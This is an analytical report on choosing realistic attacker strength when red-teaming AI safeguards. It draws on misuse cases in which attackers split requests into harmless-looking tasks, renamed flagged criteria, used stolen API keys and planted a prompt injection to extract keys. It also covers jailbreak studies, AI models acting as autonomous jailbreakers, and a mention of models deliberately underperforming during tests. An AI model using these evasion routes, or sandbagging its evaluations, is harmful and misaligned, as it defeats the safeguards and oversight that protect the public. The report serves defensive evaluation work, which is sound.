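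The evidence has gaps, as the paper acknowledges. The database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and a victim often can't tell how an attacker prepared an input. The paper's answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors because a real attacker has neither the model nor a way to query it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers a partial answer to this objection. An attacker without gradients could make random changes and keep the best ones, so a gradient attack can stand in for that slower, cruder search. This assumes attackers would search this way, and it holds only if they can make enough attempts.

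Language models made access much easier for attackers. Anyone who can type can attack a chatbot and see at once from its answer whether the attempt worked. An attacker may be able to plant a prompt injection just by sending an e-mail. Open-weight models also give every attacker the full access needed to compute gradients. The argument about easier routes still holds, however, and recent cases of misuse support it.

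### What misusers did in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical.

Several attackers got past refusals by hiding the purpose of their work. An Iranian spyware developer used free accounts registered to 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the developer, but the safeguards were less effective when the work was split into smaller tasks that looked like ordinary programming. A group in northern Yemen also hid its aims while writing guidance software for rockets. Its members already had engineering expertise and hardware, and they used several copies of Claude in place of a team of programmers. The safeguards blocked many of their requests but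 not all. After a test firing apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to ask why.

Other evasions were simple. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic used Claude to score journalists for political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political criteria, the propagandist gave them neutral names and carried on.

Some attackers avoided account bans by using other people's accounts. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news media and their suppliers. For a month the activist used only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense, so the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The activist built specialised tools to break into the targets and got inside at least 14 of 42.

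At least one criminal used prompt injection. This Russian-speaking attacker planted instructions that made an AI supplier's automated testing system reveal its keys, and tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days. The attacker wanted to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried more than a dozen routes to it, all of which failed.

Persistence was more common in these cases than exceptional technical skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had already described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate AI systems and other tools, and no longer in technical skill. A summary by the law firm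 Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), adds that 67.3% of the accounts had used AI to write malware or other attack tools.

None of the methods described above requires a gradient or a universal jailbreak. The spyware developer succeeded by asking a series of questions that weren't forbidden, and a red team that spends a month trying to get forbidden questions answered could miss that method.

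These cases all come from one company, Anthropic, investigating misuse of its own product. According to its *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds them through detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public information. The cases therefore leave out attackers nobody noticed. Suppose there are 100 crude attackers and ten skilled ones, and the company catches 80% of the crude ones and 10% of the skilled ones. Skilled attackers will then be one of its 81 cases, or about 1%, even though they are 9% of all attackers. Publishing only the most notable cases has the opposite effect, raising the share of skilled attackers. So the reports can prove that a kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is.

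They also don't show why Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic points to the additional safeguards on those models, but attackers may also have had less access to them, found the weaker models good enough, or gone undetected.

### Bans, other models and the work that remains

Unlike a red-team member, a real attacker risks a ban or arrest, but the cases suggest that this matters less to some attackers than to others. When an attacker uses stolen keys, the victim gets banned, and a weapons engineer in northern Yemen probably has little fear of arrest by American police. A ban may also come late. The Yemeni group returned to Claude after its rocket test, so it evidently still had access when it fired the rocket. It had also built simulation tools that would keep working without Claude.

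Real attackers can also switch to a competitor's product or an open-weight model if safeguards block them, while contestants in a red-team exercise must keep working on the model they are given. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a test in which Mistral Large 2, an older model, reached a harm score of 82.2% on malicious agent tasks without a jailbreak. In the Chinese case that Anthropic describes, a military researcher building software to target air defences ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude.

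Even a perfect safeguard prevents less harm if misusers can switch to another model. Suppose a misuser has a 5% chance of completing a harmful project without AI, 20% with the best unprotected model and 30% with a stronger model whose safeguards have failed. If the stronger model's safeguards are unbreakable, the misuser switches to the unprotected model, and the risk falls from 30% to 20%. A developer who compared the stronger model with no AI would conclude that the safeguards cut the risk by 25 percentage points instead of 10. In the earlier example of 1,000 misusers, the 900 who gave up might also have switched to another model.

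But the other models can't have been as good for every attacker. The Yemeni group kept using Claude although it blocked many of their requests, and the Russian-speaking criminal tried a dozen ways to reach an unreleased model. People don't usually go to that trouble if a free download would work just as well.

Finally, real attackers have to use the model's answer to cause harm, and a test that ends when the model answers doesn't cover that step. The rocket test apparently failed despite the software help. Anthropic found that most of the propaganda from the influence operations it disrupted drew little or no genuine response. State broadcasters were the main exception.

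### Does a jailbreak make the answer worse?

A jailbreak can succeed and still produce a bad answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, set out to measure this loss. They couldn't easily check whether a model's instructions for a weapon were correct, so they made models refuse harmless questions instead, mostly in biology and mathematics. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers and compared the accuracy with that of the original model. The "tax" is

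(*B* − *J*) / *B*

where *B* is the original accuracy and *J* the accuracy of the answers that the jailbreak obtained, leaving out refusals.

One jailbreak that rewrites requests reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%, from 94% of questions answered correctly to about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and how often a jailbreak got answers didn't predict how good the answers were. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused because of its own safety training, lost at most 26% of its accuracy. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, lost about as much as the smaller ones, so Nikolić and colleagues concluded that greater capability doesn't reduce the loss.

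Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five sets of science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6, with the most time to reason, lost only 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, which the more capable models were better at reading.

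The two studies used different models, questions and jailbreaks, so both could be right about what they tested. The newer one is the better guide to current models, though it covers only Claude. Its multiple-choice questions probably understate the loss, because random guessing among four options gets 25% right. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the measured loss is 25%, but it is about 36% after subtracting lucky guesses. Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test on a task for AI agents, some of them reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40%.

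The average loss of accuracy also matters less than it seems, because an attacker needs only one good method. Zhu and colleagues checked which jailbreaks got past Anthropic's filters on 25 harmful biology requests. Most almost never did. Some elaborate codes did so more than half the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third, so until recently an attacker might have had to choose between getting past the filter and getting a good answer. An automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking now evades the filters on 92% to 100% of the requests while reducing accuracy by less than 5% on each of the three protected models. Because there were only 25 requests, 23 successes (92%) are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. Even so, the result supports the researchers' advice that developers should not count on jailbreaks to spoil the answers.

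### AI programs as attackers

Boundary Point Jailbreaking is a specialist's tool, but ordinary users may not need one if they can ask another AI model to do the persuading. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak nine other models in ten-turn conversations, without further human help. The researchers present the method as cheap and accessible to non-experts, and report an overall success rate of 97.14%.

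That figure means that at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced the most harmful kind of answer for 68 of the 70 harmful requests. So many tries raise the rate, as repeated sampling does, so the results for single targets are more informative. With all four attackers combined, the target DeepSeek-V3 gave such answers to 90% of the requests, and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%, or two of 70. When the researchers asked the questions directly, no target gave such answers to more than about 4% of them, so the conversations made a difference. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests against at least one target, while Qwen3 succeeded on only 13%, partly because it kept revealing its tactics.

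In mid-2025, an ordinary user with an AI attacker could probably have broken a weakly protected model, but would almost always have failed against the best-protected one. In Jain and colleagues' 2026 contests, newer models with 15 rounds to learn from their failures still beat the strongest defender less than 8% of the time. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, however, broke every system they tested.

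Ordinary users can also carry out expert attacks by running programs that experts built. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes attack models with only a billion parameters that jailbreak much larger ones. A user needs very little skill to run such a model once someone skilled has trained it.

The best evidence of how fast attack methods spread from strong attackers to weaker ones comes from ordinary hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI agents carried out attacks largely by themselves. By September 2026 the company had seen every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, work this way, and some used free public software that provides much of the tooling. In about ten months, a method that a red-team exercise would have treated as a state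 agency's had become realistic for one person. This is one company's interpretation of its most striking cases, and the targets were mostly websites and company networks. Attacks on AI safeguards could spread faster, since a prompt is easy to copy, or more slowly, since a developer can update a hosted filter overnight.

Persistence is the easiest part of an expert's strength to automate. Someone who would give up after an hour can leave a program running all night. But the program still has to send its attempts to the developer, who can ban the account. If each attempt carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a ban, an account has only about a 30% chance of surviving 1,200 attempts. As more attackers automate their attempts, developers have to rely more on catching them and less on their giving up.

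## How do other fields decide how strong a test attacker should be?

People who test safes, smartcards, nuclear plants or airport checkpoints have had decades to work out how to choose a test attacker, usually with little data on real ones. The makers of safes and security products publish what their test attackers are allowed to do, but much of the detail for nuclear plants and airports is secret.

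### Safes

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American company that tests products for safety, rates burglary-resistant safes by how long they withstand attack. In the ratings TL-15 and TL-30, "TL" stands for "tool" and the number is that time in minutes. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two testers attack each safe, and some insurers require a rated safe to cover valuables worth more than a certain amount.

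The testers know far more than most burglars. They study the drawings and engineering specifications and then have about 20 minutes to plan the attack, according to *UL Rated Safes*, a second guide from the same vendor, American Security Safes. The retailer Safe and Vault Store adds that they may take the safe apart beforehand to see how it works.

The testers have limited time and tools. For TL-15, they may use hand tools, lock picks, portable electric tools, carbide drills and devices that apply pressure. AmSec's *AmVault TL 15 TL 30 High Security Safe Catalog* lists power saws and abrasive cutting wheels as additional tools for TL-30. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a 30-minute test takes much longer than half an hour, and so would a real burglary. The testers succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches through the door or front face. Security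 Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* also mentions a minimum weight of 750 pounds, or instructions for anchoring the safe, presumably because a burglar could otherwise carry it off and open it at leisure.

The rating is a lower limit on the time these testers would have needed to open the safe. A safe that would have lasted 31 minutes and one that would have lasted two hours both get TL-30. A jeweller whose alarm brings the police within 20 minutes can still use the rating to choose a safe. Knowing only that experts eventually opened every model would not help the jeweller choose.

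For the ordinary TL-15 and TL-30 ratings, testers attack only the door and front face, so a burglar who can reach the back or sides may find an easier way in. UL (2009) lists stricter classes, marked "X6", in which testers attack the body as well, and others in which they may use cutting torches or explosives. A buyer who looks only at the number of minutes could miss these differences.

### Certified security products

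The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating security products such as smartcards and firewalls. Evaluators look for attacks that work, then score how much an attacker needs to carry out each one. The table lists the points from the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). The last column shows the scores for an invented attack on a network device. For this attack, an expert needs three weeks, some documents that the manufacturer shares only under a nondisclosure agreement, a few hours with the device and some specialised equipment.

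| Factor | Points | Invented attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 for a day or less, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month; then 3 more for each extra month up to four months (13) and 2 more for each up to six (17); 19 beyond that | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | 3 |
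| Opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 | 4 |
| Total | | 18 |

The total gives the level of attacker needed to carry out the attack: Basic (0 to 9), Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) or Beyond High (25 or more). The invented attack is within reach of a Moderate attacker. This one attack would be enough to fail the device if the manufacturer had claimed that it resists Moderate attackers, but the device could still pass if the claim covered only Enhanced-Basic attackers.

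This method largely solves the problem of the overpowered attacker. Even when the evaluators are experts with access to the design documents, they score an attack by what it requires. An attack that depends on closely guarded documents gets up to 11 points for that alone. The evaluators also consider how long the target stays useful. If an attack takes two weeks and the key it would steal changes every week, they treat the attack as impossible.

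The standard includes a worked example, in which users choose a numerical code of at least four digits. No digit may repeat and sequences such as 7654 are forbidden, which leaves 5,026 four-digit codes. The terminal's lockout rule limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so finding a code takes about 42 hours on average. Anyone with access to a terminal could do this with no special skill, and the attack scores 1. (The text calls this "below" Basic, although the standard's own table starts Basic at 0.)

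According to the standard, its point values are not mathematically proven, and evaluators may need to adjust them. Small differences in judgement can change the result. If the invented attack took five weeks instead of three, it would get 7 points for time and 21 in total. That would rate it High, so a device claimed to resist Moderate attackers would pass. Near a boundary, evaluators may choose a value between the two on either side, but the result then depends on which value they choose.

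A more serious weakness appears if someone turns the attack into a free program that anyone can run in an hour with an ordinary laptop and no secret documents. The score drops from 18 to 1, although the device has not changed. The general method adds the effort of discovering an attack to the effort of using it, so an attack that is hard to find but easy to repeat can get a reassuringly high score.

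Smartcard evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of using it. According to a comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, more than four months of work adds 6 points if it goes into finding the attack and 10 if it is needed for each use. GlobalPlatform also notes that attacks which spread from one device to many are catastrophic for connected products, and that the scoring barely accounts for attacks made up of several parts. Weaknesses that are hard to exploit individually may also be easier to exploit in combination, according to the Common Criteria methodology.

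### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, decides on the attacker before the test. Its "design basis threat" sets out the number of attackers and their training, weapons, explosives and tactics. The published version describes several well-trained people with hand-carried weapons and an insider's help, but the exact numbers are secret. Plants don't have to defend against attacks from the air or by an "enemy of the United States".

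In a "force-on-force" inspection, a professional team with these capabilities tries to reach equipment whose destruction would release radiation, and the plant's guards try to stop it. An inspection usually includes three mock attacks over three days, with lasers instead of bullets. The result of each attack is whether the guards protected the equipment.

The commission made the threat more demanding after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed this process in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) and found it generally logical. For example, the commission's threat analysts based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells. But they also sent a draft to the nuclear industry and other interested parties for comment while they were still analysing intelligence.

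The industry's association objected to the size of the vehicle bomb and to several weapons. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each of the 65 sites $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year after that. The analysts reduced the bomb to the size the association had proposed and removed some of the weapons. The commissioners then removed two more, although one had been found in weapons caches in the United States and the other had appeared in captured terrorist training videos. They gave no reason in the memorandum recording their decision.

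The commission replied that the analysts had changed the draft after further study of the intelligence, not because the industry objected. It said it had consulted the industry during the analysis only to save time after the 2001 attacks, and had since gone back to doing the analysis first. It also resisted GAO's proposal for explicit criteria on what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against, because such criteria might restrict the commissioners' judgement. GAO remained concerned, and noted that the analysts had made changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed.

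GAO said only that the process created the appearance of industry influence. Danielle Brian, of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, called the influence "inappropriate" in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, as if GAO had established it. GAO's evidence supports the suspicion but doesn't show what the analysts would have decided without the industry's comments.

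The commission may have had good reasons not to make every plant defend against an expensive weapon. But removing the weapon from the threat also removed it from the mock attacks, so nobody would learn how well the plants would defend against it. The commission could have kept the analysts' estimate of real attackers separate from its decision about which attackers a plant must be able to stop.

Another weakness is that defenders can prepare for the exact attacker in the test. At one plant, guards left their outside positions once they had counted as many attackers as the design basis threat allowed, leaving a breach in the perimeter uncovered when a real attack might have included one more person. The plant spent $37 million on improvements and was adequately defended in a second inspection. GAO also saw an employee make gestures that may have revealed the targets, and noticed that the attacks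 it observed started soon after the agreed period began. Around that time, the commission approved a voluntary third attack, stronger than the design basis threat, for plants that had clearly won the first two. This could show how much strength they had in reserve.

The Congressional Research Service (2008) reports that Congress required the commission to consider 12 factors in revising the threat, including modern weapons and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant. In 2007 the commission published a rule that added cyber attacks and bombs carried by boat to the threat. According to GAO, the rule also clarified that the "enemy" exemption was meant for attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. The commission also moved the job of handling industry comments away from its threat analysts.

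In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted to stop leading mock attacks on nuclear plants. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that after 2028 each plant will run its own exercise while the commission's staff observe. The commission's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the new inspection programme as a whole will use about half the previous resources.

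In Habertürk's Turkish news report *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, Edward Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compares the future exercises to professional wrestling. The commission replies in the same report that conflicts of interest would be less of a concern because the exercises would be for training and no longer graded pass or fail. The reply has some merit, since a plant gains less from an easy exercise if nobody grades it. But an ungraded exercise that the plant runs itself is weaker evidence that the plant could stop the attackers in the design basis threat.

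### Airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air passengers in the United States. Its own staff test the checkpoints covertly, as does the inspector general of its parent department, Homeland Security. *Time for Congress to Expand Private Airport Screeners* (Inserra and Spaude, 2015) cites an ABC News report from that week that undercover agents in one series of tests had taken fake weapons and explosives through 67 of 70 checkpoints, or 96%.

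John Pistole, an earlier head of the TSA, had reportedly objected that such testers were "super terrorists" who know the agency's procedures better than a real terrorist would. If that is right, the testers' 96% success rate is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary smuggler would succeed. And if the testers would also get past a well-run checkpoint nearly every time, their success is only slight evidence that these checkpoints were badly run.

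But inside knowledge probably doesn't explain all the failures. Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* describes the testers as auditors, and Inserra and Spaude write that the testers used tactics common among terrorists. After more tests in September 2015, Inspector General John Roth blamed the technology, the TSA's procedures and human error. He also said, in a remark quoted at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, "We found layers of security simply missing." Missing layers would also fail to stop attackers who didn't know the procedures.

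Roth also told Congress that the TSA's own covert tests had produced similar results. This makes it less likely that his auditors were unusually skilled, but it doesn't answer Pistole's objection if both groups of testers knew the procedures. The TSA could have tested that objection by sending people through the same checkpoints with the same items, using only people who knew no more than a frequent flyer can observe.

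How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the tests. In *TSA Explains Its Covert Testing Program*, Biesecker reports that the agency has said the tests are mainly meant to find vulnerabilities. Testers with inside knowledge suit that purpose because they find more weaknesses in fewer attempts. Their success rate is a poor measure of overall security, but it can still show whether security has improved. If the same testers later got through only 70% of the time, the checkpoints would very probably have improved, even though neither rate applies to real smugglers.

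Jeh Johnson, the Secretary of Homeland Security, removed the TSA's acting head and told the agency to revise its procedures. That November, Neffenger (2015), the new head, told Congress that his immediate priority was to find and fix the root causes of the failures. At a later U.S. Senate hearing, one senator welcomed more training for screeners and criticised an earlier decision to cut their numbers. The agency therefore treated the results as evidence of real weaknesses, whatever its earlier head had thought of the testers.

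### Cryptography

Cryptographers grant their attackers far greater powers. They have long assumed that the attacker knows how the cipher works, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, and modern definitions go further. In one standard definition, the attacker may have any message encrypted, and any coded message decrypted except the one under attack. The attacker then submits two messages, gets back one of them in coded form, and has to say which it is. The cipher is secure if, for every attacker with a feasible amount of computing power,

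|Pr(correct guess) − ½| ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is a negligibly small number. The limit on computing power is essential. Someone who tries 2⁶⁰ of the possible keys to a cipher with 128-bit keys has about one chance in 3 × 10²⁰ of finding the right one, but someone who could try all of them would certainly succeed.

Cryptographers can assume such a powerful attacker because they can sometimes prove that their design survives. Typically, they prove that anyone who broke the cipher could also solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. The proof covers every attack that the definition allows, including those nobody has thought of yet. Powers that seem excessive can also turn out to be realistic. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that attackers could use the error messages of some web servers to recover an encrypted message, which in effect gave them a limited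 power to decrypt.

The proofs have gaps too. The mathematical problem may be easier than everyone thinks, and an attacker may do something the definition leaves out, such as measuring how much electricity a chip uses while it decrypts. The Common Criteria scoring covers such attacks on a product, but not weaknesses in the cryptographic algorithm itself.

### What the practices have in common

The table compares the four practices that rely on testing.

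| Practice | Attacker's advantages | Limits | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safes | Drawings and time to plan | Listed tools and minutes of working time | A class, such as TL-30 |
| Security products | Design documents | A score for what the attack requires | Level of attacker resisted |
| Nuclear plants | Military training and help from an insider | Fixed numbers, weapons and explosives | Whether the guards stopped that attacker |
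| Airports | Inside knowledge, according to critics | Not public | Share of checkpoints that the testers got past |

The clearest examples are tests of safes and security products. Testers are told a lot about the design, but their time and tools are either limited or counted in the score, and the product is rated at a level. Sharing the design makes sense because real attackers can often learn it. A burglar, for example, can buy the same model of safe and take it apart. Without this information, testers would also spend much of the test working out the design.

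Time and tools need limits for a different reason. Safes and guard forces have no security proof like the cryptographers', so a tester with unlimited time and tools would defeat all of them, and the test couldn't rank them. Stating the limits also lets buyers compare the tested attacker with the attackers they expect. The airport figure of 96% was much harder to interpret because the public didn't know what kind of attacker the test used.

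The nuclear case shows that a fixed limit on the attacker is only as good as the process that sets it. The companies that had to pay for defences at nuclear plants could argue for a weaker attacker and may have got one, whereas a safe's maker can't shorten the 30-minute test for its own product. The description of the nuclear attacker is also secret, so outsiders can't check it against evidence about real attackers, as they could with a published list of tools.

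## How strong should the attacker be in a test of an AI safeguard?

UL can use the same list of tools for every TL-30 safe because the label always means the same thing. AI developers make many different claims about their safeguards, so no single test attacker would suit them all. A developer has to work out the attacker for each test, and can do it in six steps:

1. State the claim that the test should support.
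2. Name the attackers whom the claim concerns.
3. List what those attackers know and can do.
4. Decide which of their powers to exaggerate, and write down why.
5. Fix the time and the budget.
6. Set the scoring rule before anyone starts.

If a company starts by hiring whichever red team is available for two weeks, the result may be irrelevant to any decision it has to make.

### The claim and the attackers it concerns

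A red team can test a claim about a safeguard only if the claim specifies an attacker and a limit on the attacker's effort, for example that a lone novice who spends 40 hours on a filter won't get past it. The claim that the filter is "robust" specifies neither. The AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that developers derive safeguard requirements from rules they already have. For example, a usage policy that forbids malicious cyber attacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. Read literally, that requirement is violated if anyone gets past the safeguards even once, so developers also need to follow AISI's advice to name the attackers and the assumptions.

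Many companies can start from their own safety policies when they choose how strong the attacker should be. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published such a policy. The policies METR first reviewed all used thresholds of dangerous capability. A company can use a threshold to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but it still has to decide which attackers the safeguards must stop.

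The company's claim should also be one that an attack can settle, so it should be about the filter, not the harm that the filter prevents. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, convenes people who test AI models' biological abilities in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI (2026) points out that such tests may measure a model's ability, a safeguard's effectiveness or the help that people get from a model, but none measures biological risk directly.

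Testers often skip these first steps, or at least don't report them. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cybersecurity red teams, and none of the AI papers described the stage in which a team prepares the engagement. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), by researchers at Scale AI, calls for fewer tests against abstract ethical principles and more against a product's own safety rules and what real attackers might do.

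Once the developer has named the attackers, it can list their knowledge, access, skill, time, money, feedback and fear of being caught, with the evidence for each. Some entries will be guesses, which the developer should mark. The list should include help that attackers can buy or copy. Clymer and colleagues let their red team use whatever a novice could, including other AI models, paid crowd workers and jailbreaks for sale on black markets.

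### Which powers to exaggerate

A test attacker who exactly matched the real ones would often be useless for studying a rare harm. Suppose that 200 novices a year will try to misuse a model, and that the developer wants at most a 10% chance that any of them succeeds. If their chances are equal and independent, each can have at most about a 0.053% chance of succeeding. To show this directly with 95% confidence, the developer would have to test nearly 5,700 novices and see all of them fail. That would be too expensive, so developers use stronger attackers, who succeed often enough for a test to measure. Engineers similarly run components hot so that they wear out in weeks instead of years.

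Engineers know roughly how heat speeds up wear, but nobody knows nearly as well how an attacker's skill speeds up a jailbreak. A developer should therefore exaggerate one of the test attacker's powers only for a stated reason. Two good reasons are that the test should cover the best of the real attackers, who differ in ability, and that attackers will probably improve while the product is on sale. Exaggeration can also save time, as when testers tell the attacker immediately whether an answer was good enough.

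If a test gives the red team more power than real attackers have, that power should only speed up attacks that real attackers could also carry out. In one arrangement that Clymer and colleagues consider, the red team already knows the right answers. A team member could then paste an answer into the request and ask the model to repeat it, which a real attacker without the answer could not do. The researchers would forbid this and watch for it.

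The effects of exaggerating an attacker's powers also multiply. If a developer exaggerates five powers, and each lets the attacker break the safeguard three times as fast, the attacker becomes 3⁵, or 243, times as fast. A safeguard that would take a real attacker six working weeks to break then takes about an hour. Clymer and colleagues warn that tests which are too cautious risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. It is usually better to exaggerate one or two powers and keep the rest realistic.

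### Full knowledge, limited time

Testers usually give a strong attacker full knowledge of the defence. AISI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it details of their safeguards and tools that they don't publish.

The reason is that knowledge spreads in a way that time and money don't. Once one person works out how a filter operates, or an employee leaks the design, everybody can have the information for nothing. An hour of work helps only the attacker who spends it. A leak can make every attacker well informed overnight, but it can't make a novice willing to work for another month. (If the leak is a finished method of attack, it can save them the month, so a test should also measure how easily others can repeat a method.)

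A developer may reasonably withhold whatever it can replace quickly and easily. If it retrains its filter every night, it could withhold the latest training examples from the red team, since a leak would do little damage after the next version. It can't redesign the whole system every night, so the team should get a description of the design. Clymer and colleagues say the team must know at least as much as the real attackers will. If the developer plans to publish a description of the safeguards on release, the red team needs it beforehand.

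Sharing material with outside testers is risky because they can lose or leak it. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) held workshops with AI engineers, evaluators and security specialists, then drew up a matrix of the risks of different kinds of access.

A test should limit the attacker's time and money, as tests of safes do, and the limits should match those of the attackers in the claim. If a developer believes that 95% of novices would give up within 40 hours, a 40-hour test covers those 95%. For an automated attacker, computing power matters as much as time. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computing changed how capable AI agents appeared and how difficult a task they could solve. Testers who choose a cap for convenience may therefore judge an attack program weak when it only lacked computing power.

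### The scoring rule

Testers should write the scoring rule before the first attack, because many results could count as either a success or a failure. For example, attackers broke Anthropic's prototype filters either zero or nine times, depending on how many of the ten questions an attacker had to get answered for it to count as a break.

The scoring rule has to settle what counts as a success, who judges it, and whether to count tries, requests or people. It should also cover how to treat people who quit and faults in the test software. Some requests may matter more than others. Clymer and colleagues let team members attempt requests in any order, so they can pick the easiest, although a real misuser would need certain answers before others became useful. As an alternative, Clymer and colleagues suggest sorting the requests into categories and scoring each person on their worst category.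 Someone who got every answer about one stage of a project and none about the next would then score zero.

The number of tests also needs to be set in advance. If a safeguard fails 80% of tests and the company runs three, the safeguard has a 49% chance of passing at least one. The company could then make a poor safeguard look good by publishing only that test.

It also helps to decide in advance how to respond to each result. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that won't release a model if its estimated risk is above a set limit. If the developer sees the risk heading towards that limit after release, it has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues add that a month would be too long if a universal jailbreak could let someone cause great harm within days.

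### What current guidance requires

The AI Security Institute recommends a five-step process for evaluating safeguards, but developers have to choose the attacker themselves because the process is designed to work for many threat models. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute also wants third parties to gather or assess the evidence.

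Clymer and colleagues, who include staff of the institute, are more specific in their safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. One premise is that the red team's members are on average more competent than individual novices, have at least comparable resources and have good reason to try hard. To avoid fitting the safeguards to one team's habits, the developer also doesn't train them on the team's attacks, except through ordinary patching. The researchers concede that their approach is hard to apply to harms that take only a few requests, since the developer probably couldn't react in time.

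The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight, because companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to test models with at least the methods that realistic misusers could use to draw out a model's abilities. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deception, notes that the Code also requires developers to address the possibility that a model underperforms on purpose during a test. Developers must also leave a safety margin for the limits and uncertainties of their assessment when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

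Developers can be cautious by adding a safety margin instead of exaggerating the attacker. They test against a realistic attacker but require a better result than they need, such as 30 hours of resistance when ten would be enough. Outsiders can understand a margin more easily than they can judge an exaggerated attacker. But a margin can't reveal an attack that only a skilled person would find, and novices may be copying that attack a month later. A developer who uses both a margin and an exaggerated attacker should avoid allowing for the same uncertainty twice.

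None of this guidance makes one company's test comparable with another's. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. GovAI wants companies to report in a standard form how easily people can bypass a safeguard. It outlines "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker, much like the classes used for safes.

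For attackers such as foreign intelligence services, the field lacks a shared description of a proper test. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and research. They ranked writing specifications for "top-tier AI security red-teaming" second among the most cost-effective things the field could do, which implies that no accepted specification exists. Three of the researchers who wrote the paper work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendation. Independent reviewers checked the paper for bias, and GovAI's similar complaint makes the finding harder to dismiss as salesmanship.

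### GPT-Red and its written limits

An automated attacker needs written limits even more than a human one, because a program trained to win will use any opening it gets. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. The paper calls the model's training the largest documented safety training run. The last column of the table compares GPT-Red's powers with those of an ordinary outsider.

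| Power | What GPT-Red gets | Compared with an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Place of attack | One tool response (such as a search result), or some files without special privileges | Realistic |
| Knowledge of the task | Usually the user's latest message and the text that the attack will replace or alter | Generous |
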